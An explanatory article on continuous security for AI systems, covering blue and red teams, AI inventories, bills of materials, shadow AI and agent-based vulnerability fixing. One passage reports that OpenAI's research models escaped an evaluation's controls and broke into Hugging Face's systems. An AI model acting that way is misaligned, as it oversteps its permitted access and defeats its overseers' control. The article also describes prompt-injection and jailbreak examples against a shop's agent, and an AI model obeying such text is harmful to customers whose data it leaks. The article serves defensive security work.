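# Continuous security for AI systems and the work of internal defenders and ethical hackers

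## What are blue teams, ethical hackers and continuous security, and what is different about AI?

Continuous security is the ongoing work of protecting computer systems. A team keeps track of what it has to defend, attacks it or lets others attack it, fixes the weaknesses this exposes, watches for real intruders and starts again. Organisations now apply this practice to artificial intelligence, where the things to protect include trained models, the data behind them, and agents, which are models that can act through tools, for example by running code or sending messages. Blue teams and ethical hackers do much of this work. A blue team is the group inside an organisation that defends, monitors and repairs its systems. Ethical hackers, who are not part of the blue team, look for weaknesses with permission and report what they find.

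The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives two senses of *blue team*. In the usual sense, it is the "group responsible for defending an enterprise's use of information systems", which it does "by maintaining its security posture against a group of mock attackers". The defence runs over a long period in a realistic setting, and a neutral "white team" referees. In the other sense, a blue team examines a customer's network and recommends repairs, often before a red team arrives. In everyday use, the term has come to mean the staff who defend against real attackers all year, rather than participants in an exercise.

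A red team is a group that an organisation asks to attack its systems as an adversary would and report back. In its *red team* entry, NIST describes the purpose as improving the defence by demonstrating both the damage a successful attack would do and "what works for the defenders". A report that lists only what the team broke therefore covers about half of that purpose.

The colours come from war games. In the Prussian army's Kriegsspiel, a tabletop battle, blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy, according to Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). They date the game to 1812, while Fayet and Ferey (2023), writing for the French research institute Ifri, date it to 1824 and say the US Naval War College adopted it sixty years later. In the Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran for the US government, red stood for the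 Soviet Union and blue for the United States. The US military was formally using the term "red team" by the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). Majumdar and colleagues write that red teaming moved into computing in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency set red teams to work on classified systems. They add that before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had worked in the military or in cybersecurity.

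A penetration test is narrower than a red-team exercise. The testers have a contract to attack a named system within a set scope and time. NIST's *penetration testing* entry describes assessors "typically working under specific constraints", and the matching item in NIST's catalogue of security controls, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense reproduces as *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, lists time, resources and skills among those constraints. NIST's *red team exercise* entry covers a simulated attack on an organisation's missions and business processes under real-world conditions. So a penetration test can show a company whether an attacker can get past its login page, while a red-team exercise also shows whether anybody notices the intruder.

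In 2022, a red team from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, attacked a large critical-infrastructure organisation with many sites. According to a retelling of CISA's account by WTOP (2026), a Washington news station, the team gained a foothold, moved from site to site and came close to systems tied to sensitive business functions. A demand for a second login factor stopped the team at one key system, but the organisation never detected the wider activity, even when the testers deliberately tried to provoke a response. A penetration test of that one system would have counted as a successful defence and missed the failure to detect the intrusion.

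Purple-team exercises directly address this sort of failure. Attackers and defenders share what they see while the attack runs, so a defender who gets no alert can adjust the alarm and ask for the same attack again.

A penetration tester hired from outside is also an ethical hacker. Other ethical hackers have no contract and rely on a standing public invitation. A vulnerability disclosure programme is a public channel with rules for reporting flaws and no promise of payment. A bug bounty is a disclosure programme that pays for valid reports, on terms that differ between companies. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for documents describing these channels at 264 AI vendors. They classed a document as a bounty if it offered money, as a disclosure programme if it set out scope and rules, and as a security contact if it gave only an email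 address and a few lines of text. They found no channel at 96 vendors (36%). Where a channel exists, reports go to the blue team or the engineers who work with it, because an outsider cannot change the running system.

### A customer-service agent and its parts

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that answers customers and can search a document store and send email. A customer asks whether she can return a lamp. The agent looks up the returns policy, writes an answer and emails her a return label.

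An AI asset is anything that an AI system depends on. In this small system, the assets include the model and its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The shop started with a model whose weights anyone may download and trained it further on past support conversations, so those conversations are also an asset. Another is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developers put in front of every conversation, which may be worth keeping private. *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025), from the industry body CoSAI (the Coalition for Secure AI), notes that researchers extracted Bing Chat's confidential prompts in 2023 with carefully worded queries. The document store holds policies, product manuals and letters that customers have uploaded. The email tool needs a credential, the key that lets the agent send from the shop's address, and the document store needs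 its own. The assets also include the ordinary code that joins these parts, the rented servers that run them, and the developers' test copy of the whole system, which is easy to forget and may well contain real customer letters.

One way to attack these assets is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a model will read it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. For example, a supplier could put a line of white text in a product manual telling the agent to email customers' letters to an outside address, then wait for the agent to retrieve that page. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never touches the system. In the direct form, the attacker types the instruction into the chat.

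A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce something its developer has trained it to refuse. For example, a customer might get an agent to write a forged medical certificate by putting the request inside a long story about a film script. A jailbreak gets around the model's training, while prompt injection gets around the application's control over whose instructions the model follows. Writers often blur the two. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), for instance, gives bypassing safety filters as an example of prompt injection.

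Data poisoning means planting material in the data a model learns from. For example, an attacker could open hundreds of support tickets that treat refunds without a receipt as shop policy, then wait for the next round of training. CoSAI warns that the effect may not appear until months later.

Stealing model weights means copying the file that contains them. The thief can then run the shop's model on their own machines, where the shop has no logs to check and no account to suspend, and can spend as long as they like searching it for jailbreaks or traces of the support conversations. Model extraction is a slower way to get a similar model. The attacker sends the shop's model many queries and trains an imitation on the answers.

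### Who has to fix it

Reports about the shop's agent will describe problems of three quite different kinds, and each kind needs different people.

Some will be software vulnerabilities, which are flaws in ordinary code. For example, the web address of an uploaded letter might end in a customer number, so that anyone who changes the number sees somebody else's letter. An engineer can correct the code, deploy it and check that changing the number no longer exposes other people's letters.

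A model can behave unsafely without an attacker. For example, a customer might ask how to clean a stained bath, and the agent might recommend mixing bleach with an acidic cleaner, which gives off chlorine gas. The mistake is not in any line of code, so a report of the problem has to reach the people who train or choose the model and write its prompt. They can make a repeat less likely but cannot rule it out.

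Misuse by a legitimate user is different again, because the system works as its builders intended. For example, a customer with a valid account might have the agent write several hundred polite fake invoices and send them from the shop's address. A fraud or abuse team is usually responsible for suspending the account and capping the number of emails.

Prompt injection does not fit neatly into any of these categories. The supplier who hides instructions in white type exploits the model's behaviour, but the quickest fix is to change the software so that the agent can't email strangers.

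The literature mostly sorts problems by intent instead. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* assigns accidental or unintended behaviour to safety and deliberate attacks to security. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, similarly includes adversarial threats and misuse under security, and undesirable behaviour that harms users or organisations under safety. But a report often contains no evidence of intent. The bleach advice could come from an innocent question or from a customer who spent an hour coaxing it out. Sorting by who can repair the problem sends the report to the right team in either case.

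Safety engineers speak of hazards and security professionals of vulnerabilities, but *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines both terms identically, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The paper, which surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI problems and consulted 49 experts, uses "flaw" as a broader term for any condition or behaviour that allows a breach of a stated or implied policy, whether or not anyone meant harm or suffered it.

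Companies draw these lines in different places. Only 48 of the 264 vendors in Piao and colleagues' sample mention AI weaknesses in their policies. The rate at which vendors treat a problem as in scope was 90% for model extraction, 71% for prompt injection, 45% for harmful output, 27% for jailbreaking and 17% for hallucination, in which a model confidently makes false statements. The closer a problem is to a classic breach, the more likely a vendor is to accept it as a security report. People who report other problems must use another channel. According to Longpre and colleagues, Google recognises four categories of prompt attack, accepts three in its vulnerability programme and directs content violations elsewhere. OpenAI has one form for harmful content and another for vulnerabilities.

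The term "red teaming" has the same ambiguity. For generative AI it increasingly means provoking a model into undesired or incorrect answers, as *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), people at outsourcing firms described the work as adversarial simulation, and another participant compared it to content moderation. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that probing for harmful output does not measure how well a system withstands an attacker, and that borrowing the security term can give a false sense of assurance. This criticism seems right, since a shop whose "red team" spends two weeks trying to make the agent swear would learn nothing about the risk from the supplier's manual.

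### Why a yearly test is not enough

Many organisations test a system once before launch and perhaps once a year after that. This schedule leaves gaps for AI systems, and one of them comes from the nature of the model.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack in which somebody types database commands into a web form. Programmers learned to prevent that attack by keeping commands and data apart, so that the database can never treat what a visitor types as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives both the shop's instructions and the supplier's manual as text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix this weakness, and he warns against filters that look for known phrases,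 since an attacker can always find another wording. What an attacker can achieve depends on which tools the model can use. The risk remains even after engineers block every injection that testers find, so somebody has to keep monitoring the system after testing ends.

Tests also need to be repeated, because the same model can give different outputs to the same input, depending on random sampling and the earlier conversation. Suppose a hidden instruction works on one attempt in fifty. A tester who tries it once will almost certainly see it fail. If the attempts are independent, she needs about 150 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. An attacker who makes a thousand attempts can expect about twenty successes.

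The most important difference is that an AI system can change without a software release. Suppose a penetration test in January finds nothing wrong with the shop's agent. In February the shop retrains the model on new conversations. In March somebody rewrites the prompt to make the agent friendlier. In April a manager allows the email tool to send attachments, and in May the purchasing department connects the document store to a folder where suppliers can save files. No engineer has shipped any code, yet by June a supplier can plant an instruction that makes the agent email out customers' letters. The January test covered none of these changes. If a company rents its model from a developer, the developer may also update the model.

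A continuous programme repeats a cycle of inventory, testing, fixing, monitoring and learning. The cycle runs on a schedule and restarts whenever something important changes, such as when the email tool gets a new permission.

Inventory comes first because the other steps depend on it. CoSAI judges that most organisations have limited sight of their AI systems, with models hidden in departments and deployments the security team never heard about. In the shop, the inventory should list the supplier folder in May, with the name of whoever connected it. Once systems are listed, the team can test them. Automated attacks can run after every change to the prompt, and vendors sell tools for this as "continuous automated red teaming", but these tools cover only one step of the cycle. Skilled people still go further than a scanner, so the programme keeps the annual penetration test.

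Test findings are most often wasted at the fixing stage. Majumdar and colleagues ask organisations to track each issue, rank it by risk, mitigate it and check that the fix has not caused new problems. Without these steps, they write, red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". Monitoring covers what the tests missed. David C suggests logging enough, including tool use, to spot suspicious activity, because attackers will probably have to refine their attacks and failed tool calls may reveal them early. Learning means turning each confirmed attack into a permanent test and checking the inventory for the same weakness elsewhere.

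Majumdar and colleagues would start the cycle well before there is a system to attack. They divide the life of an AI system into seven stages, from inception to retirement, and want red teams involved in each, beginning with the question of whether the problem needs AI at all. The shop could similarly have asked whether its agent needed to be able to email any address or only the customer in the conversation.

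## What belongs in an inventory of AI systems, and how is it kept complete?

An AI inventory is a maintained record of an organisation's AI assets, with their owners, data access and permissions. The blue team needs it most when something has gone wrong. If a researcher reports a hidden backdoor in a popular downloadable model, for example, the team has to know within the hour which of its systems run that model, who can switch them off and what customer data they hold. Each record therefore needs a few fields that somebody can act on, as well as the system's name.

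### One record, filled in

By June, the online shop has changed its customer-service agent four times since the last penetration test. A useful record of the agent at that point would look like this.

| Field | Entry in June |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Answers customers' questions about orders and returns; emails return labels |
| Owner | The head of customer service, by name; a named engineer can switch the agent off at any hour |
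| Model and version | A downloaded open-weight model, down to the exact release; retrained in February; system prompt rewritten in March |
| Suppliers | The model's original developer, the server company, the email service |
| Data read | Returns policy, product manuals, customers' letters; since May, a folder where suppliers save files |
| Data written | Emails; conversation logs, which go into the next round of training |
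| Tools and credentials | Document search, with a read-only key; email, with a key that can send to any address and, since April, attach files |
| Exposure | Anyone who opens the shop's website; every supplier who can save to the folder |
| Copies | The developers' test system, with real customer letters and its own email key |
| Last test | Penetration test in January, before all four changes |

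The table lists the supplier folder, the customers' letters and the unrestricted email key side by side, so an engineer can see what is wrong with this agent without attacking it. The engineer could narrow the key's permissions the same afternoon, before anyone plans a test.

The inventory needs a purpose field because a reviewer can't judge an agent's permissions, such as which addresses it needs to email, without a written record of its purpose. In its security guidance for AI systems on its Azure cloud, Microsoft tells customers to restrict an agent's functions to the minimum its intended purpose requires.

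The exposure field should cover everyone who can get text to the model, including people who cannot log in. The data-written field matters because this agent's logs become training data, which an attacker could poison. The record should give each credential's name, scope, expiry date and holder, but not the key itself. Even without keys, a complete inventory would help an intruder find targets, so the team should limit who can read it.

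Adding more fields would make the record more informative but less likely to be accurate, because busy people stop updating long forms. It makes sense to ask the owner only for the few facts that a person has to supply, such as the system's purpose, and to have software collect the technical details.

### The AI bill of materials

Much of that technical detail fits in a bill of materials. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program, with their versions and suppliers. If researchers find a security flaw in a common code library, a company can search its lists to see which of its programs contain that library. An AI bill of materials adds the models and datasets in an AI system.

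In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published the minimum they think such a list should contain, 50 elements sorted into seven clusters (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). One cluster describes the list itself, including who made it, when and with what tool. The others cover the system as a whole and its models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. The entries for each model include its producer, its licence, its known limitations, the older model it derives from and a hash, which is a short fingerprint that software computes from the model file. Changing the weights changes the fingerprint, so the shop can check that the file it downloaded is the one the developer released. The dataset entries include the data's origin and whether it contains personal information.

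These elements are voluntary and add to the ones for ordinary software, which the US agency CISA and its foreign partners revised in July 2026 in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's briefing, contrasts them with parallel obligations in the EU AI Act that will be binding once they take effect.

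The working group considered an element for how much an AI system may decide on its own, which would help defenders judge the damage from a compromise, but left it out because jurisdictions may deal with autonomy in other ways, such as safety requirements. It also warns that a bill of materials is not enough alone and has to connect to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. None of the 50 elements records who in the shop is responsible for the agent, which keys the agent holds or when it was last tested, so a bill of materials is better attached to an inventory record than used in place of one.

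The two dominant formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) sets out the current version, 1.7, as a formal standard. SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Its version 3.0, released in April 2024, added AI and dataset profiles, which are sets of fields for describing models and data.

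| | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact release, maker, licence, architecture, parameters | Identifiers, version, licence, type, evaluation metrics |
| Data | Sources, selection criteria and preprocessing of training and test data | Origin, supplier, collection, size, biases, sensitive data, anonymisation |
| Surroundings | Libraries, hardware, prompt templates | Software components, through SPDX's other profiles |
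| Risks | Intended use, limitations, safety guardrails, environmental cost | Limitations, safety considerations, compliance evidence |
| Usual reason to choose it | Vulnerability management and security automation | Licence compliance, provenance and governance |
| Planned additions | In 2.0, an agent's permitted tools, human-approval points and observed behaviour | In 3.1, hosted services, hardware, operations, safety and supply chain |

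The second-to-last row comes from *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) by Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, who helped write the SPDX profiles. Their group considered 103 candidate fields and kept 36. The group put adoption ahead of completeness, so it required only five fields for models and six for datasets, choosing the ones that real projects were most likely to be able to fill in.

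Identifying a model is harder than identifying a program, because developers do not always number their releases. In OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, the entry for Qwen-7B, an open model from Alibaba Cloud, identifies the model by the code that the hosting site assigns to one exact state of its files. The guide also explains how to list compressed variants separately, since one download page may offer several. Two of the retail group's systems might both run "Qwen3-8B" but use different files, and a test on one might not hold for the other.

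Neither current format covers agents or security evidence well. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compared SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6, the version before the current one, field by field and found that neither explicitly provided for AI security evidence such as the results of attacking the running model. The next versions would fill some of the gaps. According to OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon*, version 2.0 is due in autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December. It would record both what an agent is allowed to do and what the delivered system does. If the shop's agent has permission for two tools but the record of the delivered system lists three, someone needs to explain the third.

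The SPDX project announced the first release candidate of version 3.1 in January 2026, and features may still change before the stable release (SPDX, 2026). Its new service profile describes software that a company rents instead of installing, including the subscription terms and deployment settings. The profile should suit rented models, which a list of installed packages does not describe. In *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, Karen Bennet, who co-chairs the AI and dataset work, lists agentic AI security for the next release candidate (Bennet, 2026).

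*AIBoMGen* (2026) attributes slow adoption to low awareness and immature tools, and notes that the two standards are sometimes incompatible. CycloneDX looks like the easier choice for the shop because the shop's blue team mostly wants to look up vulnerabilities. Either format is useful only if someone fills in the fields.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, checked how often that happens. They started from 2.9 million public models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They ran each one through OWASP's free generator, which reads the model's page and produces a CycloneDX file. All the required fields were present, but fields for limitations, responsible use, environmental impact and even a meaningful description were often weak or missing.

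The required fields in a bill of materials cover little more than the document's structure and the model's identity, so a file can pass a format check and still contain almost nothing a defender wants. The generator can only copy what a publisher put on the model's page. Some of the missing facts may exist in a research paper or a company's own files, but the shop downloads its model from the same kind of page and would start with the same gaps. A buyer who receives a bill of materials from a supplier should check the optional fields first.

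The shop can keep a better record of the part it made itself. *AIBoMGen* produces the bill of materials during training and signs it, which ties the list to the data and settings the training run used. The shop's engineers knew exactly which support conversations went into the model when they retrained it in February, but by August they may not remember, and no scanner can recover the list from the weights.

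### Six ways to find unrecorded systems

A bill of materials describes a system that somebody already knows about. Suppose the shop belongs to a retail group with several thousand staff, and the group's blue team wants to find all its other AI systems. The team has six main sources, each relying on a different trace that an AI system leaves.

Cloud and deployment records are the natural starting point. The group's cloud accounts list the servers it rents, the models it hosts on them and the storage they use. Microsoft advises customers to keep a central registry of each model's origin, verification status and approval history. It also explains how to set a policy that blocks the deployment of any model not on an approved list, and tells customers to log every deployment attempt. Those logs help with discovery, since each refusal points to a department that tried to deploy a model without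 asking for approval. Deployment records miss anything outside the group's own accounts, such as a trial that an analyst pays for with her own credit card. They also tend to miss models installed on ordinary servers, because those servers look like all the others on the list.

Code search finds the AI systems that programmers build. The team searches the group's code for libraries that call model providers, for the providers' web addresses and for model files. This often turns up the prompts too. It also produces false leads, because companies keep the code of abandoned prototypes, so somebody has to match each result to a running system. Code search misses purchased software, because the group never sees its code, and agents that staff assemble in a drag-and-drop tool.

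Network logs record which outside addresses the group's computers contact. A warehouse office that sends thousands of requests a day to a model provider probably has an AI tool, even if its paperwork lists none. The logs normally show where the requests went but not what they contained, so the team still has to ask what data was sent. The logs also miss phones and home computers that never connect to the company network, and models that run on a laptop without sending anything out.

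With single sign-on, staff use one company login for many applications, and the login system records which ones they open. A related record lists the permissions staff give to outside applications, such as letting a meeting assistant read their calendar and mail. The team should check these permissions early because they show what each tool can access. Both records leave out tools that people sign up for with a private email address and software that connects with a key instead of a login.

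Spending records include subscriptions, card payments and usage charges from model providers. They reveal, for example, an AI tool that an analyst first used on a trial and now expenses every month. Free tools don't appear in them, and neither does an advertising agency's use of AI on the group's customer data, because the agency will bill for "campaign services".

Staff declarations are the only one of the six that can reveal a free tool on somebody's own phone. The team asks each department what it uses and for what. People forget, or do not realise that a feature counts as AI, and some keep quiet because they expect trouble. Letting anyone declare a tool without penalty for a set period will probably bring in more answers than reminding people of the rules. The questions should also be concrete. "Does anything write or summarise text for you?" will get more useful answers than "Do you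 use AI systems?"

### What the searches usually miss

The first five sources show no new trace when a supplier adds an AI feature to software the group already uses. The login stays the same, the traffic goes to the same address and the invoice may not change. The group's helpdesk program, for example, might start summarising customers' letters after a routine update. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), the country's cyber intelligence agency, advises organisations to seek information on AI features added to existing systems and to consider adjusting their risk management. It also tells them to find out which AI vendors can access their data, how those vendors use it, and whether any of it goes offshore. The simplest way to get regular answers is to add a duty to notify to each supplier's contract at renewal.

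Agents' credentials go missing from the inventory when an engineer shuts down an agent and forgets to cancel them. An email key, for example, keeps working for anyone who finds it. The team can find such keys by listing every active key and checking which recorded agent uses it. A key that matches no recorded agent is either left over from an old agent or used by a system nobody recorded. Keys shared by several agents need a separate check, because the logs will not show which agent sent a message.

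Test environments go missing from the inventory because developers think of them as temporary, and they usually have weaker controls than the live system. If a contractor built the shop's test copy, the only person who remembers it may have left.

A model may also run on someone else's systems. In April 2026 Anthropic, an AI developer, gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not release the model to the public because of the risk of misuse. Later that month Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. According to SiliconANGLE's summary (2026), Bloomberg's source said the group had not used it for cybersecurity purposes, and the group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

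Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence that the activity went beyond that environment or affected its own systems (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*). *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (Cal-CSIC, 2026), a bulletin issued by California's state cybersecurity centre on 28 April, reports that three people were involved. Anthropic said that by then it had revoked the access and had no other access-control concerns.

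Cal-CSIC concludes that when developers share highly capable models with outside partners, the risk includes preview environments, vendor portals and the processes that control access to them. A model's inventory record should therefore list every environment where anyone can use it, including those of partners and contractors. For each environment, it should include who can sign in, who approves new users and when access ends. Press reports did not identify the vendor, and public accounts do not establish whether Anthropic had the environment on its own list, so they cannot show that a better inventory would have prevented the access. A complete list does make it quicker to work out whose access to cut off.

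In the bulletin, Cal-CSIC also asks Californian public bodies to improve their asset inventories and software bills of materials within 30 to 90 days, and to examine their dependence on outside service providers. It reasons that if models shorten the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it, agencies will have less time to work out which of their systems are exposed.

### Estimating how many are missing

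The retail group cannot count the AI systems that all its searches missed, but it can estimate their number with a method biologists use for fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. The share of marked fish in a second catch is roughly the share of the lake's fish that they caught the first time.

Suppose cloud records find 120 AI systems and sign-on records find 90, and 72 systems appear on both lists. Of the 90 systems in the sign-on records, the cloud records had found 72, or 80%. If the cloud records found 80% of all the systems in the group, the total is 120 / 0.8 = 150. The usual way to write the formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap:

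120 × 90 / 72 = 150

The two lists together contain 120 + 90 − 72 = 138 different systems, so about 12 of the 150 are unrecorded. Cloud records miss 20% of systems and sign-on records miss 40%, so 8% of the 150, which is also 12, should be missing from both.

Chance affects the counts even when the method works as intended. The standard error here is about five systems, so the counts are consistent with a true total of roughly 140 to 160, which would leave between 2 and 22 systems unrecorded.

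The larger problem is that the formula assumes the two searches are independent, meaning that a system in the cloud records is no more likely than any other to appear in the sign-on records. This is rarely true in a real company, because official projects tend to appear in both sets of records and informal ones in neither.

Suppose the group really has 180 systems, of which 100 are official projects and 80 were set up informally by staff. Cloud records find 88 of the official systems and 32 of the informal ones. Sign-on records find 75 and 15. Both sources find 66 of the same official systems and six of the same informal ones. The totals are again 120, 90 and 72, so the formula again gives 150. But 42 systems are missing instead of 12, and nearly all of them are informal. The official systems increase the overlap, which makes both searches look more thorough than they are.

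In the extreme case, neither search can find a whole group of systems. If staff also use 50 free tools on their own phones, neither list can contain them, and the estimate stays at 150. That estimate is best read as the number of systems that these two searches could have found.

Some errors push the estimate up. If six of the 72 shared systems have different names on the two lists and nobody notices, the overlap falls to 66 and the estimate rises to about 164. The estimate also rises when the two searches find different kinds of systems. Code search finds what the group builds and spending records show what it buys, so the two lists might share very few systems, and the formula would then give a total that is far too high. The searches should also happen in the same week, since systems that appear or disappear between them distort the overlap.

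A third search of a very different kind is a good check on the estimate of 150 systems. Suppose staff declare 40 tools, and 25 of them are already among the 138 found. If the total were 150, the group would have found 92% of its systems, and about 37 of the 40 declared tools should have been among them. The actual share is 62.5%, which suggests a total nearer 220. That number is rough too, but the gap between 150 and 220 shows that the first two searches missed some of the same kinds of systems, and the 15 new tools show which kinds.

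### Keeping the inventory current

An inventory starts to go out of date as soon as the search ends. The shop's agent changed four times in five months. If each of 150 systems changed only once a quarter, the group would have 600 changes a year, or about 12 a week, and most of the records would be wrong by the time of an annual review.

It works better to tie registration to things people need anyway. The IT department can refuse to issue a key to an agent that has no inventory entry, and the purchasing form can ask for the entry number. Microsoft's policy against unapproved models does the same for deployment. Each of these checks catches only the systems that go through it, so the searches have to continue. Each record should also show when its owner last confirmed it. If three months pass without a confirmation, the team asks the owner, and if nobody answers, it has found a system without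 an owner. When a system is retired, its entry should stay open until somebody has cancelled the keys and deleted the test copy.

### Surveys of shadow AI

Shadow AI means AI tools or models in use without the security team's knowledge. Figures about it are widely cited, often secondhand. The Australian Signals Directorate, for example, reports that around 65% of organisations in one survey had been affected by an AI-related data leak, and that 13% in another had reported breaches of their AI systems. The 65% figure is hard to use because an "AI-related" leak could be anything from a stolen training set to a paragraph an employee pasted into a chatbot.

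The 13% figure matches one in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* for 2025, for which the Ponemon Institute studied 600 organisations that had all suffered a data breach. One in five of them reported a breach involving shadow AI. The share among companies in general is probably lower, because the sample leaves out every company without a breach. However, respondents could report only the shadow AI they had discovered, which lowers the reported figure. Neither number shows how many unrecorded tools a typical company has, so the retail group will learn more from comparing two of its own lists.

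### Who has to keep an inventory

Few laws require a company to keep an inventory that would help its defenders. US federal agencies have the clearest duties. An executive order of December 2020 required them to list their uses of AI, and Congress put the requirement into law in 2022. Under a White House budget office memorandum of April 2025, most agencies must update the list at least once a year, send it to that office and publish a version of it. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The list is organised by use case, such as sorting incoming benefit letters. One use case may depend on several models and a dozen keys, so the list is more useful to journalists and members of Congress than to a blue team.

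The British government's code of practice for the cyber security of AI, published in January 2025, comes closer to what defenders need. Under one of its 13 principles, organisations should identify, track and protect their assets, and keep a comprehensive inventory that includes the connections between them. In the shop, that would cover the link between the agent and the supplier folder. The code is voluntary, but ETSI, a European standards body, has turned it into a technical specification and then a European standard, EN 304 223, which a customer can require in a contract.

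Under the EU AI Act, a company must register itself and its system in a public EU database before it sells or puts into service most kinds of high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants. Public authorities that use such systems must register too, and systems for policing and border control go into a section that the public cannot see. The Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. When they do, they will probably not cover the shop, because an agent that answers questions about returns is not normally high-risk. Even when a system has to be registered, its entry will describe the product and its intended purpose, but will not show that somebody connected a supplier folder to it in May.

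## How do defenders find and fix flaws in the software around a model?

Most of the code in an AI system is ordinary software and has the same kinds of flaws as any other software. In the online shop, for example, changing a number in a web address opens somebody else's letter because the server doesn't check who is requesting it. An engineer could probably fix that in an hour, but first somebody has to find the flaw, show that it is real and report it to the right engineer. Somebody then has to check that the fix reached the live shop.

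Some companies now give most of this work to AI agents. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* is the most detailed account of this approach. In a 2026 security sprint, OpenAI used its newest models to find, validate and fix vulnerabilities in its own systems. It is turning the sprint into a permanent operation, the "Defense Factory", with five stages: inventory, discovery, dynamic validation, ownership assignment and verified remediation.

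OpenAI ran the sprint as if it were responding to a break-in. It declared an internal "code red", mobilised more than 250 people from its security, research and product groups, and covered more than 100 service areas. The work came before everything except critical business operations. OpenAI hurried because attackers can use open-weight models, which keep getting better at hacking. In *The Defender's Window*, the company's president, Greg Brockman, estimates that some of them are only a few months behind the best restricted models. The main example in OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook*, a slide deck for other companies, is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's own research models escaped the controls on an evaluation and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, using exposed credentials and a chain of vulnerabilities.

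### Inventory

Agents use cloud records, deployment settings and lists of service owners to build an inventory. It links each exposed web address to the code behind it and the team responsible, and marks any gaps. The shop's record of its agent would also need to link the address that serves the letters with the code behind it. People decide how far the review reaches and which systems the agents must leave alone.

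This work stalls when a team waits for a complete list before it fixes anything. OpenAI started fixing issues before its list was complete. Codex, its coding agent, helped build the inventory while staff gathered existing findings into one backlog, and teams closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. OpenAI does not say how many such issues were open at the start. It probably already knew about some of the 53, but fixing those first would still make sense, since an attacker can use an old flaw as easily as a new one.

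### Discovery

To find vulnerabilities, the agents need the inventory, the source code, the security policy and a threat model, a statement of who might attack the system and what they could gain. The agents' candidate vulnerabilities go into a pool with reports from existing scanners and outsiders, including bounty hunters.

A single agent with a single instruction does poorly at finding flaws in code. *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), from Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects website traffic, explains why. An agent can hold only so much text at once, and after about an hour of reading code it starts to lose the bugs it found earlier. One run found only about half of the bugs that several runs found, and mostly the simpler ones. Cloudflare therefore built a harness, which is software that gives agents tasks and stores their results in a database. Each agent hunts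 for one class of attack, and another agent creates tasks for areas that have had little attention. Cloudflare took about six weeks to get from its first written instructions to a scanner that covered 128 code repositories.

An agent with a narrow task is well suited to finding missing access checks. It can go through an online shop's web addresses one by one and test whether one customer can open another's files. Programmers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference, and the finance-software company Ramp has an agent that looks for it. According to the security newsletter tl;dr sec's *Ramp's Security Agents, How Datadog Caught Malicious OSS Contributions, Obliterating Model Refusals*, Ramp gives each of its detector agents real examples of the flaw it looks for, taken from Ramp's own code.

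People decide how much compute to use on which code. Hunting for flaws takes almost all of the compute budget for Cloudflare's harness, and the longest scan of one repository took just over 14 hours. The company therefore scans its backlog periodically and checks each new change with smaller tools. Existing scanners were little help to the agents. Cloudflare connected one, Semgrep, and the hunting agents never used it in a month.

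Engineers disagree about how elaborate a harness should be. Teleport, which makes software for controlling access to servers, put 13 engineers on similar work for a quarter and concluded that complicated harnesses were mostly wasted effort. Cloudflare's own advice to beginners is fairly similar. The company suggests starting with written instructions for one repository and adding a stage only when the lack of it is slowing the team down. The shop, with a handful of repositories, may never need more than the instructions.

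The usual problem at this stage is a lack of people to investigate findings. More scanning adds to the backlog, and Brockman calls it an "anti-goal" merely to produce findings that people then have to validate.

### Dynamic validation

To validate a finding dynamically, an agent needs the finding and an application it can start. For the letter flaw, it starts a copy of the shop, creates two customers, uploads a letter as one of them and requests it as the other. If the shop returns the letter, the agent saves the request and the response as evidence. OpenAI does not accept an argument from the source code alone as proof. An attempt can also disprove the finding or be inconclusive, and either outcome stays on the finding's record.

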